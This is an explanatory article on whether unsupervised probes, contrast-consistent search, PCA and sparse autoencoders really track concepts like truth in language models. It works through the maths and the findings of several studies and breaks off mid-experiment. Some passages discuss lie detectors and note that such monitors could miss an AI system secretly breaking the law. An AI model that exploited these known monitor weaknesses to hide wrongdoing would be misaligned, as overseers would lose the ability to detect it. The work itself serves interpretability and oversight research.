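# How to check that an unsupervised direction in a neural network tracks the intended concept

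## Directions, concepts and the question of validity

A language model is a neural network that turns words into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and converts the last layer's output into a guess at the next word. Interpretability researchers study the intermediate numbers, and often find that a single direction in the space of those numbers separates one kind of text from another, such as true statements from false ones. Some searches for such a direction use labelled examples. In an unsupervised search, which uses none, a person names the direction afterwards ("truth", "deception", "intent") by looking at what it separates, and may pick the wrong name. Biologists and statisticians have faced much the same difficulty since the 1960s, when numerical taxonomists began using computers to sort organisms into groups that nobody had defined in advance.

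### Activations, directions and scores

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of text. In a large model the list has thousands of entries, so each text becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space. Write h for the activation and w for a vector along the line. Projecting the activation onto the direction then gives the text a single score,

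s = w · h + b,

where b is a constant that shifts the zero point.

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that reads a property from activations. A linear probe is defined by a weight vector w and a bias b. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Yetman (2025) describes training a probe to predict whether a sentence is English or French from a translation model's first-layer activations, correcting the probe after every error. If the error settles at a low value, the first layer carries information about language. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true.

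A concept does not necessarily lie along a line. The linear representation hypothesis holds that many concepts form linear subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents) inside the model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites intervention experiments as evidence for it. The choice of layer also matters. In the experiments of *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), early layers appeared to capture surface features of the text, and probes fitted there generalised poorly.

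The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. For example, three true statements and three false ones make nine true–false pairs. If the true statement scores higher in eight of them, the AUROC is 8/9, about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, usually because it tracks some other attribute that is negatively correlated with the concept in that dataset.

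### One direction, several readings

If a researcher finds a direction along which true answers score high and calls it "truth", the direction might actually track common belief, the opinion of a character in the prompt, or the wording of the answer. For example, if the character is a Ptolemaic astronomer, a direction that tracks the character's opinion would give a high score to the false claim that the Earth is at the centre of the universe.

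| Question and answer | True? | Do many people believe it? | Does the astronomer believe it? | Is the answer "Yes"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Moon smaller than the Earth? Yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the Moon smaller than the Earth? No | no | no | no | no |
| Is the Moon larger than the Earth? No | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Does the Earth travel around the Sun? Yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
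| Is summer hot because the Earth is nearer the Sun? Yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The four attributes differ only in the lower rows. In a dataset made up only of items like those in the top two rows, they coincide, so a direction that tracks any one of them has an AUROC of 1, and the researcher cannot tell from the scores which one it tracks.

Using labelled data does not remove this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Yetman summarises, fitted probes to labelled true and false statements and got accuracies between 72% and 97%. On negated versions of the same statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had picked up something that matched truth on the original statements but not on the negated ones.

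### Why work without labels

Supervised discovery fits a direction that separates examples a person has labeled, while unsupervised discovery looks for a pattern using only the activations. For example, contrast-consistent search (CCS) fits a probe that gives opposite, confident scores to the "Yes" and "No" versions of the same question, and a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild activations from a few active features.

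Giving up labels lowers accuracy. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* and compared it with a probe fitted on labels. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly and the labelled probe 83.7%. Taking the model's own preferred answer, after correcting for bias towards one option, gave 67.2%.

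People make mistakes, and a probe fitted to their labels can learn those mistakes. If the labellers think that summer comes from the Earth being closer to the Sun, the best-fitting direction will track common belief, and it will score very well against those same labels. On some tasks, people are also worse than the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a gender-prediction task on which human labels were right only 60% of the time and pretrained models did far better. Burns and colleagues expected human supervision to weaken further as models take on harder domains.

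The reason that matters most for validity is that the label may describe the wrong thing. A researcher who wants to find out what a model "knows" (the information that its weights encode about the world) can label statements as true or false, but those labels describe the world rather than the model. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that an answer key records what people take to be true, and that nobody has a key to what the model knows. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the use of ground-truth labels as a stand-in for a model's knowledge among the flawed assumptions behind truth probes. A model may have no information about a true statement, for instance when its training data didn't cover the subject, and a true-or-false label cannot represent that.

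Belief and intention are harder still, because labelling an answer as a lie requires knowing what the model believed when it gave the answer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt, kept only questions on which the model's answer agreed with the facts, and called that answer the model's default belief. This procedure is reasonable for simple facts, but it doesn't help with questions that people cannot answer themselves, or with a model that has some reason to give the same false answer five times.

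Without labels to specify the intended concept, an unsupervised search tends to find whatever is most salient, meaning whatever shows most strongly in the activations. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this on public statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. Even when prompted for correctness, nearly every method produced answers that matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. This comparison revealed the failure, but someone using such a method to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways people would not notice would have no labels to compare against. Canavan and colleagues warn that the method's inadequacy may then go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

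### A threshold turns a direction into a clustering

Splitting texts into two groups at a cut-off on the score turns a direction into a clustering, which is a division of data into groups made without labels. Burns and colleagues tested one such method, which they called Contrastive Representation Clustering. It takes the line along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most and cuts it at zero. Farquhar and colleagues added k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, set to find two groups.

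A cut-off along the direction splits any set of points into two groups, even when the data has no natural gap. The search does not determine which group is "true". In their main evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which takes one bit of information from the labels. There may also be no single correct grouping to find. Grün (2018), in *Model-based Clustering*, follows Hennig and Liao in holding that a dataset has no unique true clusters, so the analyst has to say what kind of group would serve the purpose. For example, a set of statements can be divided by truth, topic or length.

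Grün sorts the ways of checking a clustering into three families.

- **Internal validation** asks whether the grouping is compact and separated: do points lie close to others in their own group and far from the other group? It needs only the data that went into the clustering, plus a measure of distance.
- **External validation** asks whether the grouping matches outside information that the clustering did not use. For a "truth" direction that normally means labels of true and false.
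- **Stability** is the degree to which the grouping returns when the data, the random seed or the settings change. A typical test draws two random resamples of the data, clusters each, and measures how far the two results agree.

Grün finds it odd to cluster data when labels are available for external validation, since one could fit a classifier to them instead. A partial answer from work on language models is that labels exist for easy statements, while researchers are interested in hard ones. But then the check covers only the easy statements, and extending its result to the hard ones requires a further argument.

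The three families of validation can also give conflicting results. Two tight, well-separated groups might divide the texts by the astronomer's opinion. Internal validation would then succeed, even though the AUROC for truth may be 0.5. A direction can also rank every true statement above every false one when the points are spread continuously, with no gap between the groups. A search that picks out the wording of the answer instead of its truth on every run would still be very stable.

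### Four claims that share a name

After reporting their accuracy figures, Burns and colleagues raised the question themselves: "in what sense is CCS actually finding 'truth' features?" A person who announces a truth direction may be making any of these claims:

1. The activations contain structure. The points form groups, or stretch along a line, more than chance would produce.
2. The structure correlates with the concept. On some set of statements, the true ones tend to score higher.
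3. The score follows the concept when correlated attributes vary. True statements still score higher when common belief, the character's opinion or the wording of the answer points the other way.
4. The model uses the direction. Changing the activations along it changes the output in a way that fits the concept.

Activations can have a clear structure that has nothing to do with the intended concept. Farquhar and colleagues applied unsupervised methods to film reviews and found a direction that separated positive reviews from negative ones. They then added a sentence to each review in which someone called Alice thinks it is positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The activations still fell into clear groups, but the main division now followed Alice's opinion, and the review's sentiment showed up only as a smaller split inside each group.

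*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses a little algebra to show how a score can correlate with a concept without following it. Let T be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Let N be a nuisance attribute, meaning one that is distinct from the target concept but may be correlated with it; here N is 1 when the astronomer agrees with the statement and 0 otherwise. The two scores to compare are s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N. Under s₂, true statements score 1 or 1.5 and false ones score 0 or 0.5, so every true statement still outranks every false one and both scores have an AUROC of 1. But s₂ changes by 0.5 whenever the astronomer's opinion changes and the facts do not. AUROC on this data therefore cannot distinguish the two scores. Klein treats this as a matter of construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a score measures the concept it is named after.

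Real probes behave like s₂. Klein trained probes to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies, using data in which occupation and gender were strongly correlated. Dozens of the probes had statistically equivalent AUROCs. When Klein changed only the gender of the person described, the probes' scores shifted by 9% to 42% of the distance between the average surgeon and the average nurse.

Von Klinski and colleagues report on a lie detector that asks the model "Did you lie?" and reads the activations at its reply. It reached an AUROC of 0.901 when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones from a prompt that set up a character such as a flat-earther. In that test, the prompt alone was enough to distinguish true answers from false ones. When both answers were placed under the character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.328, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.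 The drop shows that the detector was not mainly tracking truth. It does not identify which attribute the detector was tracking, because the change also made the true answer the less likely and less obedient of the two.

Sometimes it is unclear what a mixed score means. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) crossed truth with a character's belief, much as in the table above, using historical figures. For Darwin, one statement was "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which is false but was believed at the time. When the model was prompted to play a figure, falsehoods the figure would have accepted held up better on a truth probe than those the figure would have rejected, for all 15 figures. Playing the part may shift what the model represents as true, at least slightly. Or the probe may partly measure something else. Sturgeon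 and colleagues allow that it may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

That the model uses a direction is a further claim, because its activations may carry information that plays no part in producing its answers. Yetman compares this to a street map, which carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, although nobody navigates by that. A monitor that only reads scores can work with a direction that the model does not use, provided the score follows the concept. An attempt to change the model's behaviour by pushing on a direction requires one that the model does use.

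Only an intervention, a change made to activations during a run, can test whether the model uses a direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke a truth probe down into sparse autoencoder features and compared the features most aligned with the probe with those that most affected the model's True/False answer. The two lists shared only about 12% of their features. Removing shared features flipped the answer on up to 27% of statements. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

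Part of what the probe read affected the model's output, but that part may not represent truth. In a run on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the model did not become more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this imbalance to the loss of a truth signal that had favoured "True". Removing a general tendency to answer "True", regardless of the facts, would produce the same pattern.

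## How an unsupervised search picks a direction

A search without labels still needs a number to maximise or minimise. CCS minimises a loss (a penalty for unwanted scores), principal component analysis maximises the spread of the points along the direction, and a sparse autoencoder mainly minimises the error in its reconstructions. The direction with the best number may not be the direction of the concept.

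### Contrast-consistent search

CCS starts from questions with two possible answers. For each question, the researcher writes a contrast pair, such as "Is the Moon smaller than the Earth? Yes" and "Is the Moon smaller than the Earth? No". Exactly one of the two texts is true, and the researcher does not need to know which. The researcher runs the model on each text and records the activation at the last token (a word or piece of a word), written h⁺ for the "Yes" text and h⁻ for the "No" text.

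These activations differ for at least two reasons. The texts end in different words, and one text is true while the other is false. To remove the effect of the word, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of each half:

h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average of all the "Yes" activations and μ⁻ the average of all the "No" activations.

This works as intended only if "Yes" is the right answer about half the time. If "Yes" were always right, all the "Yes" texts would be true and all the "No" texts false, so the subtraction would remove the average difference between true and false along with the difference between the words. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets using the labels, which isn't possible when the questions are unlabelled. The effect of imbalance is hard to predict. Canavan and colleagues trained CCS probes on solutions to school mathematics problems. Training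 only on correct solutions made the probes significantly worse than training on a balanced set, but training only on incorrect solutions did no harm, which surprised the researchers.

The probe turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1,

p(x) = σ(w · h̃ + b),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into that range. Burns and colleagues read p(x) as the probability that text x is true. CCS then adjusts w and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs. The consistency loss is

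L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]².

It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every text, so CCS adds a confidence loss,

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

which is small when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text about the Moon and 0.2 to the "No" text. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both would produce a loss of 0.25. Roger (2023) calculates in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that the best constant guess is 0.4, with a loss of 0.2. A CCS probe with a loss above 0.2 therefore does worse than one that ignores its input. The best constant is below 0.5 because the confidence loss falls only when a probability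 is low. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this bias by making the loss symmetric, so that a probability near 1 also counts as confident.

The result can depend on the random starting values of w and b. Burns and colleagues ran the optimisation ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which takes no labels. To answer a question, they average the two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes":

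p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))].

For the Moon question this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. That is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes".

### Which end means "true"

If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the "Yes" text gets 0.2 and the "No" text gets 0.9, both losses stay the same, because both formulas treat the two halves of the pair alike. But the average falls to 0.15, so the answer becomes "No". A probe that gets every question right therefore has the same loss as its swapped version, which gets every question wrong.

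Burns and colleagues took whichever sign gave the higher accuracy, so a direction that is right 30% of the time counted as right 70% of the time, and no direction could score below 50%. Roger points out that even a random, untrained probe scores above 50% under this rule, so 50% is the wrong baseline.

Choosing the sign this way can also hide a failure. If a direction tracks something negatively correlated with truth, the rule flips its sign, and the result looks like a truth direction. One precaution is to set the sign on one part of the data and keep it for the rest, where a reversal shows up as low accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues did this in one of their experiments.

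In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose a way to find the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts "The Moon is smaller than the Earth" and "Paris is in Spain" into different groups. If the groups correspond to truth, one statement is true and the other is false. Joining them with "and" must then produce a false statement, and joining them with "or" must produce a true one. The false group is therefore the one where the probe puts the "and" statement.

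Burns and colleagues say only that this is possible in principle, provided the model can evaluate such combinations. It would fix the direction's sign but not confirm that the direction tracks the intended concept, because a character's opinions follow the same logic. For example, a consistent astronomer who rejects one statement also rejects any "and" statement that contains it.

Later papers still use labels to choose the sign. Canavan and colleagues take the sign with the higher AUROC, while *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) takes a majority vote over labelled examples at each layer. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fits a single sign on training data and specifies what "without labels" covers. Finding the line needs no labels, but writing pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" requires knowing the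 facts, and choosing the sign and scoring the result both need labels.

### Principal components and k-means

A simpler approach uses the contrast pairs without the CCS losses. For each question i, it computes the difference between the two activations, dᵢ = h̃ᵢ⁺ − h̃ᵢ⁻. Most of what the two texts share, such as their topic, cancels out. If truth is the main thing left, the differences point one way for questions whose answer is "Yes" and the opposite way for questions whose answer is "No".

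Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points dᵢ varies most. The first principal component is the vector v of length 1 that maximises the variance of v · dᵢ. Each later component has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Contrastive Representation Clustering, a method from Burns and colleagues, classifies each point by the sign of v · dᵢ.

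PCA has the same sign problem as CCS, because v and −v give the same variance. Vicidomini proves that, in a close variant of the method, swapping the true and false members of any pair leaves the line unchanged. Each pair enters the calculation only through the product d dᵀ, where d is the difference between its two members, and this product is the same for d and −d. The search therefore doesn't use any information about which statement in a pair is true.

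The k-means algorithm divides the points into groups instead of finding a line. With two clusters, it starts from two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. This tends to make the squared distances between points and their centres small. Farquhar and colleagues report that k-means and PCA performed similarly in all their experiments.

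Variance is a questionable guide to what matters inside a network. If the activations along some direction were twice as large, and the next layer's weights on that direction half as large, the output would be the same but the variance would be four times as great. Burns and colleagues therefore tried a third method, bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction along which the points form two tight heaps. It minimises

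[var(scores below 0) + var(scores of 0 or more)] / var(all scores),

a ratio that stays the same when every score doubles.

### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested these methods on ten datasets and six models, none of them large by present standards. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, identifying an article's topic, completing stories and answering questions about a passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over datasets and prompts. Calibrated zero-shot compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer and corrects for bias by shifting the cut-off so that half the predictions fall on each side.

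| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| First principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Bimodal salience search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
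| Labelled probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

The mean excludes T0 because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets. T5 alone accounts for well over half of CCS's average gain over calibrated zero-shot. On RoBERTa, CCS does slightly worse than calibrated zero-shot.

These results were good evidence that activations contain information about the right answer, and that a search can find some of it without labels. They were weaker evidence for the CCS losses in particular, since the first principal component does almost as well. Farquhar and colleagues credit this observation to Emmons, who put PCA at roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS. On this view, success depends mostly on the contrast pairs the researcher writes, and standard unsupervised methods can then find the direction.

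A little algebra helps to explain the similarity. Let a and b be the scores of the two halves of a pair along some direction. Then

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b).

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, much as the confidence loss requires. The last term increases the total when the two scores have opposite signs, as the consistency loss requires. So PCA on the differences already has an objective close to that of CCS. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) credits this decomposition to Belrose and colleagues.

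Schouten and Bloem also trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one loss at a time. On Amazon product reviews, the confidence loss alone gave 94% accuracy and the consistency loss alone 67%, against 93% for the two together. They found that the confidence loss favours directions of high variance, because a weight vector of fixed length can give confident scores only where the activations lie far from zero along that vector. The consistency loss, which expresses a logical property of truth, therefore contributed much less to the accuracy of CCS than the confidence loss, which favours salient directions.

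Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS would still work when a model's output was wrong. They began the prompt with absurd answers, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the Moon, hoping that the model would imitate the errors while its activations still encoded the right answers. This prefix hardly affected most of the models, but for UnifiedQA it lowered calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

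This suggests that CCS was not just recovering the model's output. The result is weak evidence about a model that represents the correct answer internally but gives a false one, because a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop in the output's accuracy may have come from the unfamiliar format. The result also depended on which activations were used. The 83.8% is for activations from the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that reads the question. With activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the output did.

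### A worked example with two axes

Suppose a prompt contains a character who has an opinion on every question, and the pair differences vary along only two axes. The value on the first axis is +1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The value on the second axis is +2 if the character thinks the answer is "Yes" and −2 if the character thinks it is "No". The character's opinion is independent of the truth, and the four combinations are equally common.

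| Correct answer | Character's answer | Position (truth, opinion) | Answer from first component | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | (+1, +2) | Yes | yes |
| Yes | No | (+1, −2) | No | no |
| No | Yes | (−1, +2) | Yes | no |
| No | No | (−1, −2) | No | yes |

The variance is 1 along the truth axis and 4 along the opinion axis. Along a direction at angle θ to the truth axis it is

cos²θ + 4 sin²θ = 1 + 3 sin²θ,

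which is greatest at 90°, on the opinion axis. The first principal component is therefore the character's opinion. It accounts for 4/5, or 80%, of the variance, and it predicts the truth 50% of the time. Truth is the second component, which has only 20% of the variance but would answer every question correctly.

The other methods have the same problem. Grouping the points by opinion gives k-means a better fit than grouping them by truth, because each point is then at a squared distance of 1 from its centre rather than 4. The CCS loss doesn't favour truth either. The two halves of each pair are exactly opposite along both axes, so the consistency loss is zero for both. With a weight vector of length 1, the confidence loss is about 0.14 along the truth axis and 0.07 along the opinion axis, and a longer weight vector can bring both values as close to zero as one likes. Farquhar and colleagues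 prove a general version of this result for any yes-or-no property of the questions.

The mistake is harder to notice when the character is better informed. If the character answers 90% of the questions correctly, the first component tilts towards the truth axis, but its sign still matches the character's answer every time. It would therefore be 90% accurate for truth and wrong on exactly the questions the character gets wrong.

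Real activations can behave similarly. Schouten and Bloem ran PCA on activations at the final full stop of statements about which country a city is in. The first component classified the statements with 51% accuracy and the second with 97%. On COPA, a dataset of everyday causes and effects, they used their own method, which looks for directions where the pair differences vary much more than the activations themselves. The top direction tracked whether the proposed cause or effect was pleasant. The second gave the right answer 70% of the time.

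Vicidomini found a subtler case by mixing ordinary and negated sentences. The first component had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with what Vicidomini calls the polarity direction (1 means the same line and 0 a right angle), but only 0.157 with the general truth direction. Along the polarity direction, sentences with the right noun tend to score higher, whether or not they are negated. For example, "The Sun is a star" tends to score above "The Sun is a planet", and "The Sun is not a star" tends to score above "The Sun is not a planet".

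Even the name "opinion" may be wrong for the direction that Farquhar and colleagues found in the film reviews with Alice's view added. They note that it might only track whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the sentence about Alice matches the word in the answer.

### Sparse autoencoders and the naming of features

A sparse autoencoder does not need contrast pairs, and it finds thousands of directions at once. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature values z, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as c + Dz, where c is a constant and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual objective as minimising the average of

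‖h − c − Dz‖² + λΩ(z).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. Ω(z) is a penalty on active features, often the sum of their absolute values, and λ sets its weight. Some designs replace the penalty with a rule. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for each input, and JumpReLU learns a threshold that a feature must exceed.

The objective favours a short description of the activations, which need not use one feature for each concept. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), with truth on the first axis and the character's opinion on the second. An autoencoder with a feature for each axis rebuilds it using values of 3 and 4, so the penalty is their sum, 7. A single feature along (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds it exactly with a value of 5, which reduces the penalty to 5. If truth and opinion usually occur together in these proportions, the objective favours one feature that mixes them.

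Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two other ways features and concepts can fail to match. In splitting, one concept is spread over several features. In absorption, a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one. For example, a feature for statements about capital cities might also carry the information that the statement is true, while a general "true statement" feature stays at zero. An inactive feature therefore does not prove that the information is missing.

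The number of features an autoencoder may use per input can also affect which ones it finds. In one experiment that the survey reports, researchers trained a TopK autoencoder on artificial data generated from 128 known features. It recovered 98.4% of them when allowed 20 active features per input, but 23.4% when allowed 50. The researchers could measure this because they knew the true features, but no such list exists for a language model.

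Training gives each feature a direction and a number, but no name. A person or another language model usually names it by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. If the top texts are "Paris is the capital of France" and "Water is made of hydrogen and oxygen", the description might be "true statements", but "sentences from an encyclopaedia" and "short statements about science and geography" would fit just as well. Choosing between these descriptions requires testing the feature on other texts, such as a false sentence in the style of an encyclopaedia, which fits the second description but not the first.

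Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis about the feature. They consider a label weak evidence if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. They also distinguish descriptions of the inputs that activate a feature from descriptions of its effect on the text the model generates. A feature could need a different name for each. For instance, a feature that is active on false statements might make the model more likely to write "however".

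## Why the search objective does not identify the concept

Burns and colleagues based the CCS losses on the rule that if a statement is true, its negation is false. They hoped that few other features in a model would follow this rule, so that searching for one that did would lead to truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the losses equally well. Their experiments suggest that unsupervised methods find whichever property is most salient in the data, whether or not it is related to the right answer.

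### Every yes-or-no property can reach zero loss

Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q. The rule could give 1 when the correct answer is "Yes", but it could also give 1 when the question mentions the Moon, or when a coin lands heads. Now define a probe whose outputs for the "Yes" text and the "No" text are

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

Putting these into the consistency loss gives

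[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0.

The confidence loss is min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}². Since h(q) is either 0 or 1, one of the two numbers in the brackets is 0, so this loss is also 0. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's answer to the question is the average

½[h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))] = h(q),

which means that the probe answers every question according to the rule.

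For example, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when a question mentions the Moon, and the reverse when it doesn't. For "Does the Earth travel around the Sun?", it outputs 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". The two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero even though the higher output is for the wrong answer.

Each term of the loss involves only the two halves of one pair, so nothing in the loss connects the answer to one question with the answer to another. Ten questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers, and each pattern has a probe with zero loss.

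Real probes never reach zero loss, because a sigmoid's output always lies strictly between 0 and 1. A second theorem from Farquhar and colleagues covers these probes. It shows that for any probe and any desired pattern of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss. The new probe keeps the original's outputs where they already give the desired answer, and replaces each output p with 1 − p where they don't.

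Suppose the original outputs for a pair are p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, and replacing each p with 1 − p gives 0.1 and 0.8. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, but it still differs from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency loss stays at 0.01. The symmetric confidence loss is the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The replacement only reorders these four numbers, so this loss also stays at 0.01. But the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) falls from 0.85 to 0.15, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No".

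### Which probe does training reach?

The theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training would find them. A rule such as "the question mentions the Moon" probably leaves some linear trace in the activations, while a coin tossed outside the model leaves none. On a small dataset, a probe with thousands of weights might fit the coin tosses anyway, but the fit would not carry over to new questions.

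When several properties are detectable, which one a method finds depends on its inductive bias, the tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others. The prompt, the model, the form of the probe and the optimiser all contribute to this bias. In a post accompanying the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues conclude that any case for CCS must rest on empirical claims about these biases, because the loss gives no reason to expect the method to find truth.

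A CCS probe might be accurate because the losses select truth, or because truth was the most salient difference between the two halves of the pairs in that dataset. Both explanations predict high accuracy on ordinary film reviews. Their predictions differ when something else is more salient than the right answer, and Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding rival properties to the text.

They used three models: Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights); T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also studied; and a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. In each experiment they compared an ordinary prompt with a modified one and trained every method from 50 random seeds. A probe fitted on labels gave an upper limit, and an untrained random probe gave a lower one. They reported all the seeds, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept the run with the lowest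 loss.

### Banana and Shed

In the simplest experiment, the texts were film reviews followed by a label, "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues randomly chose "Banana" or "Shed" for each pair of texts and added it to the end of both. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods' accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the texts by the added word instead. CCS sorted them by the word with 100% accuracy on a substantial number of seeds but not on others, although the runs differed only in the probe's starting values.

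*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains how the added word can still affect the difference between the two halves of a pair, even though both end in it. A model may represent combinations of features along their own directions, including the combination of the added word with the label. The word on its own should cancel out of the difference, and a probe that gave both halves the same score would have a high consistency loss.

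Let r be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let s be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The table gives the value of four features in each half of a pair.

| Feature | "Positive" half | "Negative" half | Average of the halves | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | r | r | r | 0 |
| Label | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Word combined with label | r | −r | 0 | r |
| Whether the label is correct | s | −s | 0 | s |

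The word cancels out of the difference. The label gives the same difference for every pair, so subtracting the mean of each half removes it. The last two rows remain, and both are positive in one half of the pair and negative in the other, as the consistency loss requires. The combination of word and label therefore satisfies the CCS objective as well as the correctness of the label does. Whichever of the two is larger in the activations has the higher variance.

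An irrelevant word added to the data did not mislead the search for every combination of model and dataset. When Chinchilla had to choose between two topics for a text, the correct choice remained more prominent than the added word. PCA and k-means still found the correct choice, though some CCS seeds found the word. The instruction-trained model was also more resistant to the added word. These exceptions fit the salience explanation.

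### Alice's stated opinion

Few real datasets have "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each example, but many contain somebody's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran the experiment with randomly chosen opinions from Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert everyone copies. The main division followed her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One sentence stating her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B. The instruction-trained model showed a similar pattern only after several emphatic repetitions. This further supports the salience explanation, because the repetitions made the opinion more prominent without changing the review.

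The results fit equally well with the other reading that Farquhar and colleagues mention, that the direction tracks only whether the word in Alice's sentence matches the label. Such a direction would predict her stated view perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that the methods can miss the sentiment, but it doesn't show that they found a representation of what a character believes. One way to separate the two readings would be to state Alice's view without using either label word, as in "Alice would happily watch it again".

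Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, a smaller model, and found a weaker effect. The first principal component still classified the sentiment with 68% accuracy when Alice's view was in the prompt, while CCS averaged 56%.

### Alice's implied opinion

In the next experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options. The prompt included worked examples with Alice's answers, but not her answer to the question being tested. In the modified version, she answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and the prompt explained that she disliked capitalism and avoided the word "company". Half of the test texts were about companies.

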